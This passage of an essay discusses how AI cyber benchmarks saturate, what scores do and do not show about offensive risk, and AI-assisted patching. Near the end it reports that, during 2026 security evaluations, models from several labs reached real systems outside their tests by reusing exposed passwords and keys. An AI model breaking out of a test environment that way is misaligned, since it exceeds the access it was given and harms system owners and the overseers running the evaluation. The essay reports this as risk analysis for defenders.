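The case against benchmarks is that they quickly stop being useful and are a poor guide to what happens next. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who had dismissed public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025 because his company's agents had beaten them all within four weeks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished from one another.

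ExploitBench saturated within months. In July 2026, the best models reached its most serious outcome in about half of the tasks, and OpenAI then reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, says that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen solutions to the old ones in training. Either way, a reader who saw only the 100% would overestimate how reliably the model can exploit recent flaws.

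AISI's own ranges have the same problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Because every completed run succeeded, the pass rate can't separate the two Astra models or show whether a successor is better. Time and cost can still be used for these comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less per run.

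Both readings can be right because they involve different inferences. A benchmark can show that a model has gained an ability, which is enough reason to prepare. It is much weaker evidence of how many people will use that ability, whether defenders will stop them or how large the losses will be. Results like "Zero Energy" also make a late warning more likely than a false alarm, since AISI has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly this year.

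### The same abilities in defence

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If the owners find and fix a flaw first, and users install the update, attackers can no longer use it.

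Benchmark scores also don't translate directly into better defense, because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that works, release it and get users to install it. Benchmarks cover only the first two steps, and the repair tests show that a patch can stop a crash and still break the program.

The delay before installation is also becoming more dangerous, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. CSIS notes that attackers now start scanning for a new flaw within minutes of its CVE announcement. A benchmark that measures how well a model repairs code does not measure whether it can exploit a flaw before users install the fix.

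Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders at first. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on.

Much of the available protection doesn't depend on AI. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. CSIS recommends layers of defence, so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker the whole network. Many of Mythos Preview's most damaging exploits combined several flaws, which gives defenders several chances to stop or notice an attack.
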